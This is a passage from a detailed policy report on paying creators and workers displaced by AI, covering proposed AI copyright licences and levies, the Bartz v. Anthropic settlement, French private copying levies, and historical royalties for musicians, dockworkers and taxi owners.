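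The plan has not advanced much. The government extended the consultation to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). A second paper, on whether AI output can be copyrighted, was due around the same time. By October the committee had gone quiet and that paper was months late, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

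Meanwhile, a court has weakened the case for the licence. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge found, provisionally and on the facts of that case, that the training was fair dealing, a use that the Copyright Act permits without payment. If this view survives, Indian developers need no licence, and Parliament would have to impose the royalty on companies that have not infringed copyright. But the judge also reasoned that training would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources, a problem that a single mandatory licence would remove.

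Another limit comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which lets a country permit copying without consent only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer argues that a licence narrow enough to pass this test would leave developers exposed to some infringement claims, and that broadening it to cover them might make it fail. For instance, a Munich court has found that copyright can be infringed when a model repeats a training text word for word. The best argument that a licence limited to training would pass is that any one work matters so little in a training set that its owner loses no important income. If that is right, no single author should expect much from the royalty either.

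### The European Parliament and the 5–7% fee

The European Parliament considered a flat charge and then turned against it. In June 2025 Axel Voss, the German member who wrote the first draft for its legal affairs committee, called for an immediate duty on providers of general-purpose AI to pay for protected content. The proposed resolution named no rate, but in its explanatory statement Voss suggested a simple flat payment of perhaps 5–7% of worldwide turnover until the EU had a permanent solution (European Parliament's *Draft Report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025)). A company with €10 billion in revenue would have paid €500–700 million a year.

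Even some creators' groups had doubts. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Statement on the Draft JURI Report by MEP Axel Voss* (2025) called the idea bold but legally ambiguous. A single payment covering all uses looks like permission for them, including past copying that the owners regard as theft. The draft also gave no rule for dividing the money.

Parliament adopted the final resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). It asked the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences sector by sector, open to individual creators and small firms, and to look for a way to pay for past uses. It insisted that a copyright owner's refusal be respected. It opposed any scheme that gives AI providers a global licence to train in exchange for a flat-rate payment, and wanted providers and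 copyright owners to negotiate prices that reflect the content's value. The 5–7% fee remains only in the explanatory statement, as Osborne Clarke points out, and members do not vote on that text. The resolution is not binding, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

Parliament's rejection of the flat rate protected the owners' right to bargain, but the flat rate would have been the easiest payment to collect. Sector-by-sector negotiation suits record companies and news publishers, who have lawyers and a catalogue that developers want. A literary translator working in Slovenian would need a society to negotiate for her, and that society would have much less to offer the same few AI companies.

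### Writers who would rather refuse

A higher price would not satisfy many writers, who do not want to supply a system built to replace them. The European Writers' Council, a federation whose member organisations represent 250,000 writers and translators, surveyed its members and found that more than half claimed the right to refuse any use of their work under any condition. Only about 15% were ready to license, and they wanted full control, limited uses and a substantial payment. The Council's *Feedback of the EWC on the Draft Report* (2025) therefore rejects every mandatory licence, including mandatory collective licensing, and calls for developers to ask permission first. The Council considers a five-figure sum the minimum for a single use of one book.

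The societies answer that works will usually be used whether or not a collective licence exists. Developers have already copied vast numbers of works, and the large publishers are already selling. Dederding told the British committee that without a collective licence, a wide group of creators has no access to that market. The CLA also presents its scheme as permission-based, so an author who objects can stay out. This is a good answer for the CLA's licence, but it doesn't help with an extended licence, where an author has to find out about the scheme before she can leave it, and it doesn't apply at all to India's. Societies also have a financial interest, since they fund themselves by deducting from fees, and even they preferred extended licences in the Council's questionnaire.

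Refusing to license is also weak protection against displacement. If 85% of translators withheld their work, developers could train on the other 15%, on texts whose copyright has expired, and on translations owned by governments and companies. The system might be somewhat worse, but it would probably still replace translators in most commercial work. A translator who refused would keep control of her books, but she would give up the licensing fee and probably still lose her clients.

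### Who was left out when there was a defendant

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American class action by authors against the developer of Claude, shows how narrow a copyright claim can be even when a rich company agrees to pay. In 2025 the trial judge ruled that training on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. On the judge's reasoning, the company would have owed the authors nothing more if it had bought and scanned the books.

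Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covered 482,460 works. Some of the other copies were duplicates, and most of the rest didn't meet the settlement's paperwork requirements. A book counted only if it had a standard identification number and someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Authors outside the United States often don't register because their own countries don't require it, so a German novelist could have no claim even if an American novelist whose book was in the same pirate library had one.

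Claims covered more than 90% of the listed works by the end, up from 54% eleven days before the deadline. The increase followed what the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* describes as the Guild's own aggressive push to remind authors. Fewer than a tenth of those eligible usually file claims in class actions, according to some estimates cited in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). A fund can evidently reach most of the people it is meant for when it has a public list of titles, a deadline and a few thousand dollars to offer per book, but a fund for lost clients would have no such list.

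The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By September, 449,731 works had been claimed, and Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) put the first payment at about $2,204 per work, due by 15 November where a work's owners agreed on how to divide it. Another $450 million was still to come, which adds roughly $930 per work after the lawyers' remaining share, for a total of about $3,100 before further interest. Fees, expenses and a reserve for costs take about 8% of the $1.5 billion, no more than a large music society deducts. An author normally shares the $3,100 with her publisher. It is also a one-off payment, well below the five-figure minimum that the European writers have in mind. At $10,000 for each listed title, Anthropic would have owed $4.8 billion.

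Few refused the settlement money. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list. This need not contradict the European surveys, because the settlement resolved a claim over past piracy and gave Anthropic no permission for future training. An author could accept the money and still object to AI as firmly as before.

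### People with no works to license

Collecting societies license copyright, so they can pay for the use of existing works but not for the loss of future work. The European Writers' Council likewise distinguishes remuneration for what goes into an AI system from compensation for the damage its output does to the market. A retired novelist with thirty books in a training set would be paid for all thirty, although she has lost nothing to AI. A translator who published one book and then lived on technical manuals for twenty years would be paid only for the book, even if AI took away the income from the manuals.

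In one passage of its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament came close to proposing the second kind of payment. It asked the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets when the providers demonstrably divert traffic and revenue from them. An outlet would be paid for lost business, regardless of how its articles had been used. But the passage covers only the press, and no freelancer can document her losses as easily as a news outlet can by comparing its visitor numbers before and after.

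Many displaced people own no copyrighted works. A taxi driver who loses fares to robotaxis has no copyright in the way he drives, even if a company learned from recordings of it. A call-centre contractor may have supplied thousands of conversations used to train a voice system, but if anyone can license the recordings, it is probably the firm that made them. Open Future criticises India's plan because it would pay only rightsholders, while the damage extends far beyond copyright.

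Writers who have sold all their rights are in the same position as the driver. Under Upwork's default contract terms, a freelancer's work belongs to the client once the client pays, and translation agencies commonly ask for the same. If a collecting society later licensed ten years of translated manuals for AI training, the royalty would go to the companies that commissioned them, including those that have since replaced their translator with AI.

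## Levies on blank media and copying devices

A collecting society can sell a licence to a law firm or an AI developer, but not to everyone who copies music at home, because nobody can see who does it. *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011) traces the usual solution to Germany, where the highest civil court found in 1964 that rightsholders could not enforce a ban on private copying. Enforcement would have meant searching people's homes. The 1965 copyright law therefore introduced a private copying levy, a charge on devices or blank media that pays rightsholders for copies people lawfully make at home.

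Of the schemes that already work, these levies are the closest model for paying people who have no counterparty. Someone who copies a song at home hasn't broken the law, the importer who pays the levy has copied nothing, and the songwriter doesn't have to prove that anyone copied her song. The law presumes that people who buy a phone will copy something onto it. A fund for displaced translators would need a similar presumption, because nobody can trace a particular lost job to AI.

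Private copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026) from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies.

### How France arrives at €14 for a phone

France charges a levy of €14 on a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage, the top band of its tariff. The best independent account of how it charges the levy is *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée*, by Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues (2022). They wrote as inspectors for the finance and culture ministries, so they were independent of the collecting societies but not of the government, which has long supported the levy.

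A commission sets the tariff. Rightsholders have 12 of its 24 seats, and manufacturers and importers, as one group, and consumer groups have six each. The commission orders a survey of what people have copied onto their phones in the past six months. It leaves out copies from illegal sources and values each remaining copy at 15% of what rightsholders earn from a licensed equivalent, such as a paid download. It then adjusts for storage capacity, and the three groups bargain over a final discount.

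Suppose, with invented numbers, that rightsholders earn 70 cents from a paid download and that the survey finds 300 lawful copies on the average phone. Each copy counts for 10.5 cents, so the total is €31.50. A discount of 55%, the French average, reduces the charge to about €14.

Bargaining can easily affect the levy more than the survey does. For a standard external hard drive, the calculation gave €52, but the commission settled on €6. The phone tariff still relied on a 2017 survey, and the adjustment for phones with over 32 gigabytes was based on five people's answers. The commission valued copied films using 2010 prices for DVDs, Blu-rays and cinema tickets. Better surveys are possible, since Germany questioned nearly 16,000 people for its last general revision, while the recent French surveys averaged about 600.

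Between 2010 and 2021, representatives of rightsholders, who had the most to gain, missed 2% of the commission's meetings, while manufacturers' representatives missed 20% and consumers' missed 47%. Five of the six manufacturers' representatives resigned in 2012 over the balance of seats, and the commission did not resume work until 2015. In 2022 several consumer groups declined to serve another term, partly because they felt they had too little influence. French rates for phones of 32 and 64 gigabytes were about twice the average in six other European countries. This evidence is consistent with capture, but France also has a tradition of generous support for culture, to which the inspectors attribute its high rates.

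### Where the €14 goes

Copie France, which the collecting societies run jointly, bills manufacturers and importers when they put devices on the French market. The levy is cheap to collect because Copie France deals with a limited number of companies instead of tens of millions of phone owners.

The surveys determine how much of the levy money goes to each kind of work, and the law fixes the shares of authors, performers and companies. The table applies the 2021 division of all French levy money to the levy on a single phone, with amounts rounded to the nearest cent.

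| Kind of work | Part of the €14 | Authors | Performers | Producers or publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music and other sound | €7.42 | €3.71 | €1.86 | €1.86 |
| Film and television | €4.20 | €1.40 | €1.40 | €1.40 |
| Text | €1.19 | €0.60 | – | €0.60 |
| Images | €1.19 | €0.60 | – | €0.60 |

The societies must then spend a quarter of what they receive on cultural projects. Most of those that publish their administrative costs also keep between 6% and 15% to cover them. If costs are 10%, €1.40 of the €14 goes to administration, €3.15 to cultural projects, €3.00 to producers and publishers, and €6.45 to authors and performers. Some of the money passes through two or three societies, each of which can make a deduction. All of the levy money for SACEM, the main music society, passes through an intermediary that distributes none of it itself.

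Even €6.45 is too high, because music publishers take part of the authors' share. Alaoui and colleagues put the average payment to authors and performers in 2020 at €600, but their figures for eight societies average about €410 across 184,000 recipients. Depending on which average is right, individuals received between a quarter and two-fifths of the €296 million that Copie France collected that year.

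The median payment was only €80. The societies don't know whose works people copied, so most of them divide the money in proportion to other royalties, such as those from streaming. At SACEM, 88% of recipients shared 10% of the money, and the top 1% received an average of €26,107. SOFIA, a society for writers, divides the money more equally, because societies for text and images pay part of it as flat sums. Its median payment was €128. Levy payments usually make up between 40% and 80% of what small recipients get from their societies, but only because the total is so small.

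The pattern was the same for recorded music elsewhere. Kretschmer cites the accounts of six Belgian authors, which an artists' lobby group collected. One of them, whose records sold 650,000 copies, received €582 from the levy and about €164,000 in total royalties.

### Social and cultural funds

More than 20 countries have laws that direct some levy money to social and cultural purposes, according to CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026*. These include artists' pensions, training, films and festivals. In Kretschmer's data for 2009, the share of levy money used for such purposes ranged from nothing to a third.

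In France, the compulsory quarter comes to about €75 million a year and, together with other money, pays for more than 10,000 grants. In 2020, two-thirds of the budget went to new works, 27% to live performance, and the rest to training and arts education. The societies give music festivals about as much as the culture ministry's regional offices and the state agency for popular music combined. This spending supports the arts, but a displaced musician receives money from it only if a funded project hires her.

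During the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, the French government temporarily let societies use their cultural money for direct financial aid to rightsholders, and several set up emergency funds for members who had lost work. A singer could get help because her concerts had stopped, even if nobody had ever copied her recordings. This aid came closer to compensation for lost work than anything else levy money has paid for in France. But societies could keep recipients' names secret, so outsiders couldn't check who benefited. It is unclear whether societies may support individuals in need outside an emergency, and the inspectors asked the government to settle the question.

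### Charging buyers who owe nothing

When every phone carries a levy, people who buy phones for work pay it too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that countries may not charge the levy on equipment clearly reserved for uses other than private copying. In France, a company can sign an exemption agreement with Copie France or claim the money back. A firm that buys 500 phones without an agreement pays €7,000 in levies and then has to apply for a refund.

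Few professional buyers in France obtain exemptions or refunds from the levy. In 2021, these covered about 7% of the phones and 11% of the tablets they bought. Inspectors calculated that exempting all such purchases would reduce the levy's revenue by €45 million a year, or around 15%. Buyers are not necessarily entitled to all of that, since an employee may well copy music onto a work phone. A buyer has to show that private copying is unlikely, which is why the exemption agreement with France's central public purchasing body leaves out phones and tablets, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale. In a parliamentary question, a deputy nevertheless accused Copie France of wrongly keeping large sums because buyers had been discouraged from claiming or didn't know how.

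France also charges some phones twice. Since 2021, a refurbished phone in the top band has carried a levy of €8.40, even if the importer paid €14 when the phone was first sold in France. Germany exempts refurbished phones if the levy has already been paid there.

### Buying across the border

Importers can avoid a national levy more easily when customers order from abroad. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German website that sold blank discs to Dutch customers without paying the Dutch levy. It held that a country that permits private copying must make sure rightsholders receive their compensation, even if the seller is abroad. This is hard to enforce, and Copie France, for example, has limited means of checking sellers on online marketplaces.

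The French levy on external hard drives shows how quickly a high rate can reduce the sales on which it is collected. An international study in 2013 put the average charge at €18.09 in France, compared with €7.62 in Germany and €5.59 in Belgium. By 2015, unofficial imports made up 29% of the French market, according to market research the inspectors received from the manufacturers' association, which has an interest in lower levies. In 2018 the commission cut the rates for the largest drives by almost 90%. It made a similar cut for USB sticks a year later, after the levy had reached 20 to 45% of their average price. Phones are less vulnerable because the €14 levy is only about 3% of the average price of a new phone.

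Governments sometimes reduce a levy to protect border trade. CISAC reports that Paraguay did so in 2024 with a decree for its shopping and tourism trade. The decree halved levy revenue from imported devices. Rightsholders objected, and a new decree restored the levy in 2025.

### What levies do to prices

The evidence is unclear on whether buyers ultimately pay the levy. The French Ministère de la Culture's *Commission pour la rémunération de la copie privée* states that manufacturers and distributors pass it on to them. Kretschmer's study for the UK Intellectual Property Office, the first independent assessment of the European system as a whole, compared retail prices in 20 countries in 2011. The levy on one Hewlett-Packard printer ranged from €0.72 to €56 in the countries that charged one, but the printer cost about the same in Germany, where the levy was high, as in Britain, which had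 none.

The price of an iPod Touch rose more closely in line with the levy and VAT combined, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.29 for the printer. Apple may have been able to pass on the levy because its customers had no close substitute. But Scandinavian countries have high VAT and high prices in general, so the levy may explain little of the correlation.

For three years, Spain collected no levy on devices that had previously carried one, and prices did not fall. Either sellers had been paying the levy out of their own margins, or they kept the saving. Alaoui and colleagues could not estimate how much of the levy French buyers pay, because manufacturers keep their pricing confidential.

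Even if buyers bear the whole levy, the cost is small. CISAC's global study estimates it at €3.19 a year per person for a family of four with many devices and €1.14 per person for an elderly couple with few. France collected more, about €4.10 per inhabitant in 2018. The levy on a phone is a small enough part of the price that few people are likely to change what they buy.

### Whether the levy matches the harm

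EU law requires compensation for private copying to reflect the harm to rightsholders, but the rates in Kretschmer's study are hard to explain that way. Kretschmer called the system as a whole "deeply irrational". France collected €2.60 per inhabitant in 2009 and Romania two cents, though French people almost certainly did not copy 130 times as much. Levies covered blank media in 22 EU countries, MP3 players in 18 and personal computers in only four.

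He also doubted that anyone could define the harm. If the harm is a lost licence fee, the argument is circular, because a law that permits home copying leaves no licence to sell. If it is a lost sale, someone who copies her own CD onto her phone has probably not caused one, since she was unlikely to buy the album again. She may also have paid for the copy already. If people would pay €12 for a CD they couldn't copy and €13 for one they could, a record company that charges €13 has sold them the right to copy, and a levy charges them for it again.

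Kretschmer concluded from this that no compensation was due for copies people make for themselves, family and friends. He thought a levy could make sense as the price of a broader permission, such as the right to share files online. In 2014 Britain allowed people to copy their own music without a levy, but the High Court annulled the rule a year later because the government had not shown that the harm was negligible.

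The collecting societies draw the opposite conclusion. CISAC's global study, prepared with other rightsholders' organisations, finds that total revenue in 2023–24 was about the same in real terms as in 2007–10. The study presents this as evidence against the complaint that levies keep growing without justification. But if people now copy less because they stream, level revenue means rightsholders receive more for each copy. Revenue has also swung widely in individual countries despite the steady total. German collections fell from €307 million in 2020 to €221 million in 2021 after the two sides renegotiated the rates.

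### How a charge base goes out of date

In 1992, when the record industry was worried about digital tape, the US Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders and the blank media for them, but not on ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the device copied music from a computer's hard drive. Congress did not amend the law in response, so the levy never reached the iPod or the smartphone.

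Canada's levy covers blank audio media, and in 2004 the Federal Court of Appeal refused to extend it to the memory inside MP3 players. Revenue dwindled as people stopped buying blank CDs. CISAC reports that levy revenue in Japan has also fallen sharply, because the list of covered devices has not kept up with technology. It estimates that a levy on phones, computers and tablets could raise up to €212.7 million a year there, although rightsholders would receive that money.

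France avoided this decline because its commission can add devices without a new law. The levy began with audio and video cassettes and covered 20 kinds of device or service by 2022. Phones brought in 68% of the money in 2020. However, the commission is open to capture, because delegating the list gives claimants a say in what to charge next. A legislature that instead fixes the list in law risks losing the levy's base.

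Extending a levy to more devices cannot help once people stop copying. Streaming accounted for 67% of French recorded-music revenue by 2021 and paid downloads for 1%. Rightsholders sought payment for a new kind of copy, the songs and films that subscribers store on their phones to play offline. Dutch collecting bodies wanted the computer makers HP and Dell to pay for these copies. On 16 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided that they fall outside the private copying exception (Golunova, 2026, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*). The streaming service holds the source of the copy and encrypts it, so the subscriber has not really made a copy herself, and the rightsholder can already be paid through the licence.

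Whether levies should cover online storage is still in dispute. The same court ruled in 2022 that a copy in the cloud can be a private copy, but that countries need not charge the storage company. The Netherlands instead adds a surcharge to phones, tablets and computers. According to *Copie privée* (Rees, 2026), a senior official in France's culture ministry argued before the commission for extending the levy to online storage.

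French rightsholders now want a substantial increase, to up to €24 for a phone and €26 for a tablet, according to Latombe's parliamentary question *Grille tarifaire de la redevance copie privée*. They also want up to €30 for a computer, a device on which France has never charged the levy. Rees (2026) reported in November, in *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d’euros*, that this, together with cloud copies, could bring in another €100 million a year. Another member of parliament, Violland, asked the government in *Hausse des barèmes de la rémunération pour copie privée* to wait for an independent study of the effects, especially on refurbished devices.

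The old tariff needs revision. Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026) still starts with phones of up to 135 megabytes. According to the minutes of the Commission copie privée (2025), France's highest administrative court has hinted that the rates are becoming obsolete. But an outdated tariff can be too high or too low, and new surveys might find less copying.

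### Carrying the levy over to AI

A levy is better suited to compensating people for jobs they lose to AI than for the use of their work in training. The companies that train large AI models are easy to find, so a collecting society can ask them to buy a licence. But nobody can observe which illustrator would have got a job if the client had not used AI, just as nobody knows who copied a song at home.

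Martin Senftleben, a professor of copyright law in Amsterdam, designed his proposal for that purpose. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), he argues that AI output will replace human work in fields from journalism to music, and that copyright law could make AI providers pay for this through a levy on output that can take the place of human literary and artistic work. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds to improve the working and living conditions of human authors. The levy would not depend on where a company trained its model, so companies could not avoid it by training abroad, as they might be able to under India's proposed licence.

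Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has called for a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a central European fund for new works and the cultural sector. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. Mistral would benefit from that protection, and its foreign rivals would pay the levy too. The European Parliament had just opposed a similar bargain.

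The think tank Open Future would also put a levy on revenue, but only from services that use models trained on publicly available information. In its *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), Paul Keller argues that this revenue is a better base than individual acts of copying, because the value of a model often becomes clear only once people use it. The collector also wouldn't need an itemised list of the training data. Open Future has not settled the rate or how to divide the money.

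| Scheme | Who pays | Charge base | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| French private copying levy | Manufacturers and importers | Devices, mostly by storage capacity | Rightsholders (three quarters) and cultural projects (one quarter) |
| Senftleben's levy | Providers of generative AI | Output that can replace human creative work | Social and cultural funds for authors |
| Mensch's levy | Commercial AI providers active in Europe | Revenue | A European fund for culture |
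| Open Future's levy | Providers of services based on models trained on public information | Revenue | Undecided, but not only copyright owners |

Senftleben's base follows the harm most closely but is the hardest to measure. A provider's accounts don't show which subscriptions replaced an illustrator and which were used only to summarise emails. A collector would probably have to survey users, as France surveys phone owners, and the two sides would again bargain over the result. Levying all AI revenue avoids this, but then a hospital that uses AI to write up patient records helps to pay for films. The French experience suggests that few such customers would claim refunds, even if they could.

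Revenue from AI is a more durable base for a levy than a list of devices, because the levy applies whatever device people use, including devices not yet invented. But that revenue can shrink while AI use grows. A software company can include AI in an office package without pricing it separately, and someone who runs a free model on her own computer pays no AI provider.

Paying into funds avoids the question of how much each work contributed to a model, but most creators want payment for their own work, according to ITPro. Funds appeal partly because dividing the money among all creators would give each of them little. In an invented example, a 1% levy on €20 billion of European AI revenue raises €200 million, which is €200 each for a million creators before costs. The same money could pay for 10,000 grants of €20,000, enough to live on for some months or to retrain, but a panel would have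 to turn down 99 of every 100 creators. Under rules like those for most French grants, the panel would choose good projects rather than people who had lost work, so an illustrator who had already left the profession and had no project to submit would get nothing.

Open Future's levy could reach people outside copyright, such as volunteers who write for online reference works. But they would qualify because they had contributed to public information, whether or not AI had cost them any income.

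## Charges on a new technology paid to the people it displaced

A few schemes have charged a new technology to pay the people who lost work to it, unlike private copying levies, which pay people for works that others might copy. American musicians won a royalty on records in the 1940s, dockworkers won one on container cargo in the 1960s, and several Australian states charge taxi and ride-hailing trips to compensate taxi owners. In 2026 American politicians and drivers proposed similar charges on robotaxis. The older schemes raised substantial sums, but much of the money went to people who had not lost work.

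### A royalty on records

In the late 1920s cinemas replaced their orchestras with sound films, and roughly 20,000 American musicians lost theatre jobs within a few years. Radio stations later replaced live bands with records. According to the Music Performance Trust Fund's history of its own origins (2022), the copyright law of 1909 gave composers a right to payment for recordings of their music but gave performers none. A violinist who lost her job in a cinema orchestra also had no contract with a record company.

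Her union, the American Federation of Musicians, could still pressure the record companies because they needed its members in the studio. Its president, James Petrillo, stopped all recording from 1 August 1942. At a Senate hearing the following January, senators repeatedly asked him what he wanted and from whom. He replied that the musicians had gone on strike "against the machine" and wanted more work. He said that musicians, unlike the iceman ruined by the refrigerator, had made the product that replaced them. Petrillo said he wanted to use the bandleader Paul Whiteman, who was doing well out of records, "as a club" to get work for unemployed members.

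In the National Association of Broadcasters' *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a bulletin of excerpts with hostile commentary, radio stations objected that they owed these musicians nothing because the radio industry had never employed them and had not replaced them. The union had grown from under 10,000 members to 138,000 since the invention of the phonograph, and Petrillo could not say how many members earned their living mainly in other trades. These objections were reasonable, but the union could win without answering them because the record companies were running out of new music to sell.

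Decca settled in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, and before they settled, Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's request to end the strike. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on records into a fund that the union controlled. The Music Performance Trust Fund gives the rate as 2.5% of gross sales, but press reports from the 1940s describe a scale in cents, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record, with 2.5% only for records that cost more than $2. On that scale, the royalty on an ordinary record was closer to 1%.

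The royalty was easy to collect because a few companies made nearly all the records. By 1947, after roughly four years, it had brought in $4.5 million, or about $33 for each of the union's 138,000 members in 1943. The union divided the money among its local branches in proportion to their membership, and the branches used it to pay musicians for free public concerts. A small-town branch that had never had a theatre orchestra therefore got as much per member as a city branch that had lost dozens.

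In 1947 Congress passed the Taft–Hartley Act, a general law on unions, which barred employers from paying unions except through jointly run welfare and pension funds. This made the musicians' fund illegal. Petrillo called a second recording strike in January 1948, and it ended that December when the two sides agreed to create the Music Performance Trust Fund, which was independent of the union. The trust also spent its money on free concerts. Musicians who had lost their jobs could earn a fee by playing at these concerts, but the trust did not compensate them for losing their jobs.

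The best-known figures on how little this paid come from Petrillo's opponents. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a letter by the session musician Jay Berliner in the union magazine *Allegro*, quotes a 1956 *Reader's Digest* attack, which said the trust had spread $2.08 million over 179,000 people in the previous year. That averaged $11.60 each, less than an American factory worker earned in a day. Berliner adds that most of the recipients made their living outside music. He sides with the recording musicians, and the article was hostile to the union, so neither is a neutral source. But the average is plausible, since the union's own total for 1943 to 1947 works out at about $8 a member per year.

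### The musicians who paid for it

The payments were small, but the bigger problem was who bore their cost. A record company cares about the total cost of a recording, so it pays the players less if it also has to pay into a trust. Recording musicians came to see the royalty as part of their own wages. Berliner writes that Petrillo also diverted their pay rises to the trust, along with a $25 payment that film musicians had received for every film sold to television.

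From 1951, television producers had to pay the trust 5% of a programme's budget before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80% of the programmes concerned avoided the charge by using recorded music from foreign libraries. The charge was supposed to support live musicians, but it gave producers a reason to use recordings instead, depriving the trust of revenue and American musicians of work. Berliner also reports an accusation from the time that Petrillo had moved $275,000 of the trust's money into a pension fund for senior union officials.

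In Los Angeles, musicians led by the trumpeter Cecil Read sued the federation for $15 million and founded a rival union, which took over bargaining for studio musicians in 1958. The federation made peace in 1961 and agreed to let members vote on their contracts. Petrillo had demanded the trust's record money for musicians without work, but the federation agreed to give half of it to the musicians who had played on the recordings, who had plenty of work. It later settled the lawsuits for $3.5 million.

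### A royalty on container cargo

Until the 1950s, dockworkers loaded most cargo piece by piece. Once shippers packed it in containers, a small gang with a crane could do in hours what had taken days. New York had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the mid-1950s and a few thousand by the end of the century. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, could have refused to handle containers, but it let employers use them in return for a royalty on each ton. In a case about the New York royalty fund, Judge Richard Owen explains that the fund followed negotiations in 1968 and was meant to compensate dockworkers for work lost to containers. Unlike the cinema violinist, the dockworkers had employers to bargain with, and the contract made those employers counterparties.

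New York's dockworkers also won a guaranteed annual income. From 1966 it covered 1,600 hours of pay a year for registered men who had worked enough in an earlier year. The 1968 contract raised this to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week. A man who found only 1,300 hours of work was then due pay for another 780, or $3,900 at a hypothetical wage of $5 an hour. He had to report for work and could lose guaranteed hours if he refused a job.

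Of the payments unions won in this period, the guarantee came closest to compensating workers for displacement, because it paid a worker more the more hours he lost. It was also expensive, since employers had to pay men for whom they had no work. Employers complained that some men reported at the hiring hall in the morning and then left for another job. They covered the cost through charges on the port's labour and cargo, which gave shippers a reason to use cheaper ports. The guarantee did nothing for young people who would have become dockworkers if containers had not arrived.

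The royalty is still in force. The charge on cargo, which also finances other benefits, rose from $5.10 to $5.45 a ton in 2018, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, a public list of the contract's amendments. At that rate, the charge on a container with ten tons of cargo would be $54.50. The CRCC Fund, which collects the royalty centrally for 14 Atlantic and Gulf ports, tracks ships, voyages and tonnage in a single database, which it says has saved millions of dollars in administration. Cargo tonnage is among the easiest charge bases to administer because ships are hard to hide and ports already weigh cargo.

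But shippers can avoid the charge by moving cargo to another port. In 2014 the employers and the union cut the charge to 55 cents a ton for Caribbean cargo in several ports in Florida and along the Gulf, and in 2016 they extended the discount to 2018. The Commission's list gives no reason, but shippers on these short routes could probably have switched to terminals outside the contract and paid no charge. The discounted charge still brought in $5.50 for the same ten-ton container.

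### Who gets the container royalty

A dockworker must work a minimum number of hours to receive the royalty. SAGCD-ILA's *WGMA LOCALS ONLY* (2021), a notice to union members in ports from Brownsville, Texas, to Lake Charles, Louisiana, set the minimum at 1,200 hours a year (about 23 a week) from October 2021. Members must also average 1,000 hours a year. Retiring members who meet that average need only 500 hours in their last year.

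This is the reverse of the guaranteed income. If new equipment cuts a worker's year from 1,500 hours to 1,100, he loses both 400 hours' wages and the royalty. A colleague who works 2,500 hours keeps his full payment and may even gain. If a port shares $10 million equally among 1,000 workers, each gets $10,000. If 200 of them fall below the minimum, the other 800 get $12,500 each. Seniority usually decides who gets hired first on these docks, so established members are the least likely to fail a strict test. That gives them a motive for capture, although it does not prove that they wrote the rule for that reason.

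A minimum work requirement is sensible because without one, somebody who worked a few weekends would receive as much as a full-time docker. The payments are also large enough to attract people. In 2012 the employers' association said that the average eligible worker had received about $15,500 in 2011. It wanted to limit the royalty, which it regarded as a bonus no longer connected to the jobs lost to containers. The union answered that its members had earned the money by accepting containers, and it kept the royalty.

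The container royalty gives today's dockworkers a large share of the gains from a technology that made their predecessors redundant. Few of those predecessors still work on the docks, and workers displaced by the next machine will stop receiving the royalty when they most need it.

### A dollar on every taxi ride

Australian states limited the number of taxis for decades, so the licence to run one became an expensive asset. Some owners drove their own taxis. Others leased the licence to an operator or hired drivers, who typically kept about half of the fares. Uber then brought in thousands of new drivers. They were people, not machines, so this was not strictly automation, but the states had to decide what to do for people who had lost income to a rival that apparently owed them nothing.

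Victoria passed a reform in 2017 that abolished the old licences and compensated their owners. Owners got A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of the next three, up to A$250,000. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Commercial Passenger Vehicle Industry Act 2017 reforms* (2019), the government paid A$329.5 million to 4,139 licence holders, an average of about A$79,600 each. It also set up a separate fund for owners in hardship. To cover the cost, Victoria has charged A$1 on every taxi and ride-hailing trip since July 2018. The state's tax office collects the charge, mostly from the companies that take the bookings.

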